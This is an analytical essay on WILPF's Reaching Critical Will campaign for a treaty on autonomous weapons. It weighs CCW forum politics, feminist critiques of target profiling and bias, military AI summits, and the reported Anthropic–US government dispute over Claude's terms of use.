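Acheson disagreed with some of the experts. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had proposed larger and more inclusive datasets as a remedy for bias. Acheson objected that this would give armies and police still more data about people who had not agreed to it, and wanted to ban weapons that target people instead. The privacy objection is fair, but it does not show that better data would leave error rates unchanged.

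Acheson is less careful in the report when counting opinions. Early on, Acheson writes that "several" participants supported an outright ban on weapons that can target people or that lack meaningful human control, but towards the end writes that it is "clear that most states want a ban on autonomous weapons". Most of the speakers may well have wanted a treaty, but many governments want one that prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest, the two-tier approach the Secretary-General has also called for. Acheson adds that the world wants a ban too, citing Stop Killer Robots' own overview of 29 submissions from organisations, scientists and industry.

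The article's account of the opposition has a similar problem. Acheson says that "a few delegations" were wary of a process that would compete with the expert group, and names Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States as objecting to a "parallel" workstream. But Australia, speaking for 21 states, also argued that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". If all 21 were among the 96 governments present, they made up more than a fifth of the total. Acheson quotes the statement accurately, but the article includes no other argument from these states.

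Their case isn't hard to reconstruct. The expert group had a text, a chair and a deadline, and it had the major military powers at the table. A second forum could give those powers an excuse to stop negotiating in the first, and small missions would have to cover both. Most participants answered that the consultations complemented the group's work, as the resolution required. Others were blunter about Geneva. Brazil spoke of a "diminishing culture of consensus" in which states behave as if they could veto even an agenda. Egypt doubted that a mandate almost ten years old could catch a moving target. (The group is about that old, but its mandate at the time dated from 2023.)

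The expert group's chair was invited to New York to brief everyone. In his speech, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he welcomed the newcomers and told them they could attend the group's meetings as observers or, "even better", join the CCW.

### Taking the treaty elsewhere

If consensus blocks a treaty in the CCW, the states that want one can negotiate it elsewhere, as states have done before. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to tighten their existing rules on landmines, so Canada invited the governments that wanted a full ban to draft one separately, and they signed it in December 1997. Norway did much the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations, and a treaty followed in 2008. For nuclear weapons, campaigners used the General Assembly, which voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, in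 December 2016 to open talks.

Acheson helped run the nuclear campaign, and the programme's writing on autonomous weapons expresses the same impatience with vetoes. In its May 2025 editorials, Varella wanted negotiations to start and Acheson wanted states to "establish and conclude" them, but neither said in which forum. Amnesty International asked for a General Assembly resolution launching negotiations in 2026.

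The Assembly could have enough votes to move the talks out of the CCW. Its paragraph on future negotiations passed in 2025 by 138 votes to 5, a far wider margin than the nuclear talks ever had. But that paragraph was about negotiating in the CCW, so some of the 138 would presumably not vote to move the talks, and the states behind Australia's statement had said as much.

A treaty without the main military powers might not change anything. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three earlier treaties, and they are among the countries best placed to build autonomous weapons. Most members would be giving up weapons they were not going to make. The recent history of the mine ban is also awkward for campaigners. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. The programme's record lists all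 five among the states that explained their votes on that year's landmine resolution.

The campaigners' usual reply is that a ban also affects countries outside it, by making the weapon disreputable and harder to finance, sell or use alongside allies. The history of landmines gives this some support. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991. That restraint gave way under pressure in 2024, when it agreed to supply them to Ukraine. The 2025 plenary votes in the programme's record suggest that a treaty made without the great powers can come close to universal approval or leave a large bloc permanently opposed. The landmine resolution passed by 159 to 1 with 19 abstentions, and the resolution on the nuclear ban passed by 119 to 45 with 12 abstentions.

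Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines. People can photograph a mine and dig it up, but autonomy is often a matter of software. The same drone may fly with or without a human choosing the target, and outsiders would struggle to prove which had happened. This difficulty seems a stronger objection than the absence of the great powers, because it would also weaken the treaty among its own members.

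Campaigners have a better argument when they compare Geneva with a forum that no single state can block, which Stop Killer Robots wanted when it welcomed the 2024 resolution. Such a forum at least lets the majority write the rules it believes in. Under Geneva's consensus rule, the same powers whose absence would weaken an outside treaty can weaken the text during negotiations. Costa Rica argued in May 2025 that a weapon is easier to regulate before armies have deployed it at scale, and that every extra mandate uses up some of that time.

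SIPRI has argued that "treaty or no treaty" is a false choice. Governments can change their own rules on testing and legal review, or agree on common standards, without waiting for a diplomatic conference, and agreed elements can be useful whatever legal form they take. Stop Killer Robots partly agrees, writing in its summary of the submissions to the Secretary-General, which Acheson quotes, that voluntary norms "could be useful interim steps, but they are not enough". The two organisations differ mainly on whether interim steps lead towards a treaty or replace it. After more than a decade of talks, the campaign has some reason to suspect that they replace it.

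Governments have so far raised leaving the CCW more as a threat than as a plan. In September 2026 six governments co-sponsored a forum in New York with the ICRC, the UN human rights office and others. According to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations to begin at the CCW review conference. The review conference then agreed to more talks but "no firm commitment", in the words of the headline of Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments that want a treaty can now wait for the expert group until 2028 or start without the states that are holding it up. Starting without them will depend a good deal on how many of the 21 states behind Australia's statement can be persuaded to join.

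## The feminist case against autonomous weapons and military AI

Reaching Critical Will doubts that autonomous weapons would comply with the law of war, and that doubt alone can be enough for a government to support a treaty on them. But its own argument is feminist and anti-militarist, and it leads to demands that few governments would consider. Acheson wrote most of this argument. Acheson's *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (2020) is a 14-page version for activists. Acheson's *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) summarises two papers that followed that October, on patriarchy and on gender-based violence. The fullest statement is Acheson's *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an 18-page submission on military AI in general. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal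 autonomous weapon systems* still lists the guide and the two papers as resources, so they count as current positions.

Acheson reuses much of the wording from one text to the next, so the changes are easy to spot. In 2020 they wrote that it would be "very difficult" for an autonomous weapon to exercise prudential judgement, the ability to apply principles and past experience to a particular situation. In 2025 they called it "impossible". AI had improved a great deal in those five years, and the new text offers little to justify the stronger word. One of the authorities it adds, a US Air Force lawyer writing in 1999, said only that computers "may never" replicate the logic of war.

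### Sorting people into targets

An autonomous weapon that attacks people needs a way to recognise them. Its sensors pick up heat, a shape or a face, and its software compares the signal with a "target profile", a stored description of what the weapon may attack. Acheson calls such a system a "categorisation machine" because it treats a person as a member of a class and can kill them for resembling its other members. Campaigners call this treatment of people digital dehumanisation.

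The nearest precedent is the "signature strike", in which American drone crews attack people whose behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. Analysts look for the patterns in video feeds, email and mobile phone data, and their assumptions about what a militant looks like affect what they find. Acheson worries that programmers will write those assumptions into the weapon, where nobody will question them during an attack. Renic and Schwarz argue similarly in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that autonomous weapons continue a long history of systematic killing that degrades both the targets and the people doing the killing. Schwarz is one of the scholars Acheson quotes most, so the paper is not independent support for Acheson's argument.

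This is a good argument for banning weapons that target people, but a much weaker one for banning all autonomous weapons, because profiling an incoming missile does not dehumanise anyone.

### Bias by gender and race

Following the researcher Ingvild Bode, Acheson identifies bias in a system's data, in its design, and in its repeated use, when earlier outputs become the basis for later decisions. Most of the examples are civilian: facial recognition does worse on darker skin, voice recognition works poorly on women's voices, and a court program rated a woman of colour as more likely to reoffend than a white woman.

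UNIDIR (2024) cites a review of 133 AI systems in which 44% showed gender bias and 26% showed both gender and racial bias. The researchers had collected systems already known to be biased, so these percentages don't measure how common bias is among AI systems in general.

Deliberate discrimination is a separate danger. A government could program a weapon to look for people of a certain skin colour, people wearing religious clothing, or trans women, and better software would find more of them.

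The programme's best example concerns men. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Israel's Lavender system marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them so that the military could bomb them, often at home. The human check mainly confirmed that the target was male, which one source said took about 20 seconds. WILPF (2025) told the UN consultations in New York, "This is gender-based violence." The reasoning is that the military was using sex as a proxy for being a fighter, which takes away civilian men's legal protection. The Israeli military, which WILPF does not quote, told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was a database and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

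Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* argues that even if programmers could translate humanitarian law faithfully into software, the software might reproduce or magnify the law's unequal effects on men and women.

Lavender produced names, but people approved them and dropped the bombs, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. If the reporting is right, its use shows that a human check can be worthless, which matters for any treaty that relies on human control.

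### Masculinity and military power

Acheson argues that armies teach a version of manhood in which strength and protection mean being ready to kill, and that training breaks down any empathy that gets in the way. An autonomous weapon would complete this process because it has no empathy. Acheson also draws on the sociologist Judy Wajcman, who argued that gender relations are "materialised in technology", so machines reflect the outlook of the society that builds them.

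UNIDIR reports that 92% of software professionals are men and that women make up only a third of diplomats in disarmament meetings. Acheson doesn't think recruiting more women would solve the problem, since in their view the outlook persists whoever the engineer is. *Presentation on gender, weapons, and power* (Acheson, 2018) argues that gender norms also influence what people are allowed to say in disarmament talks and what seems credible there.

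This part of the case is the hardest to test. Governments have more obvious motives for wanting the weapons, and the guide lists several, including speed, accuracy and keeping their own soldiers alive. The guide also predicts that autonomous attacks will provoke "a violent masculine response" in the communities they hit, but gives no evidence for this.

The guide's argument is stronger against the claim that robots, unlike soldiers, will not rape. Acheson replies that commanders order sexual violence and could program a machine to commit it. This shows that using machines would not rule out sexual violence. But soldiers also rape without orders, and the weapons' defenders seem to be right that machines would not.

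### Police, borders and profit

The guide predicts that autonomous weapons will spread from armies to police forces and border agencies, which could use them to suppress protest. Acheson's most detailed example is Anduril, which moved in the opposite direction. It started in 2017 with contracts for perimeter surveillance at military bases, then built towers on the US-Mexican border, and later won contracts for surveillance and attack drones. The same company can sell much the same technology to armies, police forces and border agencies.

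Acheson writes that venture capitalists invested nearly $100 billion in military technology start-ups from 2021 through 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet received about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022, and almost half of that went to Microsoft. The submission doesn't separate weapons work from ordinary computing in these totals. The figures show that the firms have a large financial interest in military spending, but not that profit makes governments fight.

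Acheson proposes abolition as the remedy, which is the subject of their book *Abolishing State Violence*. In an essay for the Center for War Studies, *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, they describe it as tearing down violent institutions while building others in their place. Governments would move money from armies, police and arms makers into housing, education, jobs and food security. Acheson presents this programme and the argument about target profiles as one case, but a reader can reject the programme and still accept the argument, which doesn't depend on it.

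### What the programme wants

WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) calls for a treaty that prohibits the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. In their reports on the talks, Acheson and Varella endorse a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates others, and Acheson insists that the treaty ban all systems that can target people.

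The two positions are closer than they sound. The guide defines autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control, so a complete ban would not affect weapons under such control. In practice, the programme wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons and any others that operate without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. But the definition used in Geneva depends on what a weapon can do, so a complete ban under that definition might cover some missile defences.

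WILPF also wants a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons until there is a treaty. It asks banks and pension funds not to invest in the weapons, and engineers and scientists to pledge never to work on them.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and regretted that the draft report did not include one. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it warned about police use too. In a joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General that August, the ICRC president called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". But the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

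WILPF goes further by opposing any use of AI by armies and police. Its 2024 submission ends by urging states and activists to "dismantle the structures of state violence as a whole". Stop Killer Robots' submission on military AI calls a treaty on autonomous weapons "one critical component" of a comprehensive response, a broad position but one far short of abolishing armies.

### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

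The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The Assembly asked for views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, and wanted states to understand the technology better to "harness the benefits while minimizing the risks". In WILPF's submission, Acheson rejected that premise, called prohibition "the only responsible path" and urged states to stop using AI in the military domain altogether.

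Acheson's submission mentions supply chains and resource allocation among the military uses of AI, but most of it is about targeting, surveillance and policing. Only its arguments about personal data, profit and the environment could apply to a program for ordering spare parts. Acheson acknowledges that the environmental figures for data centres come from commercial AI, and doesn't estimate how much military AI would add.

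Governments have also discussed military AI at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. All three produced voluntary texts:

- The Hague, February 2023: 57 states agreed a call to action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.
- Seoul, September 2024: more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", as RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) records.
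- A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China declined, according to Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit*. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) doubted that there would be a fourth.

The programme does not appear to have published its own statement on any of these summits or on the American-led political declaration, and Acheson's submission mentions neither. In May 2025, Varella welcomed the first two summits, only a month after Acheson wrote that "governance is insufficient" because of the profits and power at stake.

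The disagreement with REAIM is mainly about the remedy. The summits' expert commission, GC REAIM, also warned of internal repression and environmental damage, but wanted governments to deal with them through responsible governance. Acheson has fairly good evidence against relying on that. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in early 2025, and an American standards agency removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to partner scientists. The poor result in Spain fits the pattern, but it also makes a ban look remote, because governments that won't sign voluntary principles are unlikely to give up the technology.

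### The Anthropic dispute

By the time the expert group met in March 2026, a dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic had put autonomous weapons in the news. Varella used the dispute in the *CCW Report* to argue for a treaty. By her account, the Department of War pressed Anthropic to change the terms of use for its model Claude, which prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

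Varella quotes what is reportedly the key clause in OpenAI's contract. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore applies only where another rule requires human control. No treaty explicitly does so, and the department can rewrite its own policy, which makes the clause a better argument for binding law than Anthropic's statements.

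Anthropic is an awkward example for the programme to cite. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that today's systems are "simply not reliable enough". That objection could disappear as the systems improve, but WILPF's would not. Anthropic also supplied the military, though Acheson had asked technology companies to refuse all such work. Varella notes that US forces went on using Claude in the war on Iran and had reportedly used it in the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

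Varella adds that the dispute gives context for the American refusal to accept the term "human control" in Geneva. That may be true, but some delegations were already trying to delete the term a year earlier.

Her report covers Iran and Gaza in one sentence, which says that innocent people were "already paying the price" of digital dehumanisation. She wrote it less than two weeks into the Iran war. Journalists later reported that the AI-enabled Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

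If the officials are right, the school case supports the programme's wider concern about military AI. Like Lavender, it does not involve a weapon choosing its own target.

### Whether smarter weapons spare civilians

The United States put the opposing case to the expert group in March 2025. It said that autonomous functions can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk to civilians. It argued that if a computer's decision saves lives on the battlefield, using the computer is "more ethical and more consistent with the law" than letting civilians die, and that states should not favour "the dumb weapons of the past".

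Varella replied that experts had warned that language models sold to armed forces gave "worthless" advice. Governments had promised that drones would be precise, she said, but drones had killed thousands of civilians, and Lavender had been instrumental in killing civilians in Gaza. She also pointed out that the new US administration had just fired its top military lawyers.

Her evidence gives good reason to distrust promises of precision, but it doesn't refute the American claim, which was conditional. To refute it, she would need to compare civilian deaths with those other weapons would have caused in the same attacks. The United States offered no such comparison either, at least in the remarks she quotes. The complaint about language models also concerned much weaker systems than today's. Her point about the lawyers is probably the best of the four, since an accurate weapon spares civilians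 only if the people using it want to spare them.

Some scholars also dispute the moral argument. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critics who object to the weapons because machines lack compassion or human understanding. Acheson concedes that people are fallible and violent, but thinks mercy remains possible with a human in charge. How often soldiers show mercy is a factual question, but Acheson also claims that letting a machine kill a person crosses a moral line, which is a value judgment that casualty figures would not settle.

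### Whether better data would help

UNIDIR treats bias as something engineers can reduce. Its 2021 paper *Does Military AI Have Gender* has a section on countering bias in machine learning, and its 2024 factsheet describes bias as a risk to operational efficiency.

Acheson objects to UNIDIR's more inclusive datasets on ethical grounds, because they would give armies and police data taken without consent. But the evidence favours UNIDIR's view that better data reduces error. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which Acheson cites in a footnote as a study of bias in facial recognition, also found that companies criticised in an earlier audit had since cut their error rates, most of all for darker-skinned women.

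Acheson's point about deliberate targeting would be a stronger answer. Better data might save someone whom a weapon would have mistaken for a fighter, but it would only make people easier to find if a government has decided to hunt them because of their ethnicity.

### Whether the frame narrows the coalition

A treaty needs the support of governments that have armies and intend to keep them. Many of the 159 states that voted to harness the benefits of military AI might support limits on autonomous weapons, but a campaigner who tells them that the real problem is militarism, capitalism and the police could put them off.

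There is little sign that this has happened. The number of states ready to negotiate passed 70 while the programme was writing in these terms. WILPF is also not alone in making the feminist argument, since Stop Killer Robots' *Killer robots, feminism… and a feminist foreign policy?* presents a ban as a feminist issue. Varella keeps her closing requests to diplomats narrow. In March 2026 she asked them for strong elements and a negotiating mandate, but not for the abolition of state violence. Some governments may still have stayed away because of the wider message.

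*Transformative Disarmament* (Arimatsu, 2021) describes an early version of the same dilemma. Before the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the men who led the peace movement decided to press for international arbitration instead of disarmament, which the great powers did not want. A women's league delivered a disarmament petition anyway, with over half a million signatures. The conference set up a court of arbitration but did not disarm anyone. Whether the moderates were right depends on whether one thinks arbitration was worth having without disarmament, and the programme would presumably side with the women.

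Feminists disagree about this too. Arimatsu notes that they have no single position on weapons, and *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter on meaningful human control, draws on three schools of feminist thought. There are differences even within WILPF. Its Zimbabwean section joined two other groups in a separate submission, which the 2024 UN General Assembly document prints directly after WILPF's own. The three groups wanted to ban weapons that target people without a human operator's input. They would let companies sell other autonomous weapons to states with ethical guidelines, once developers had eliminated bias and tested the weapons outside the war zones of fragile countries.
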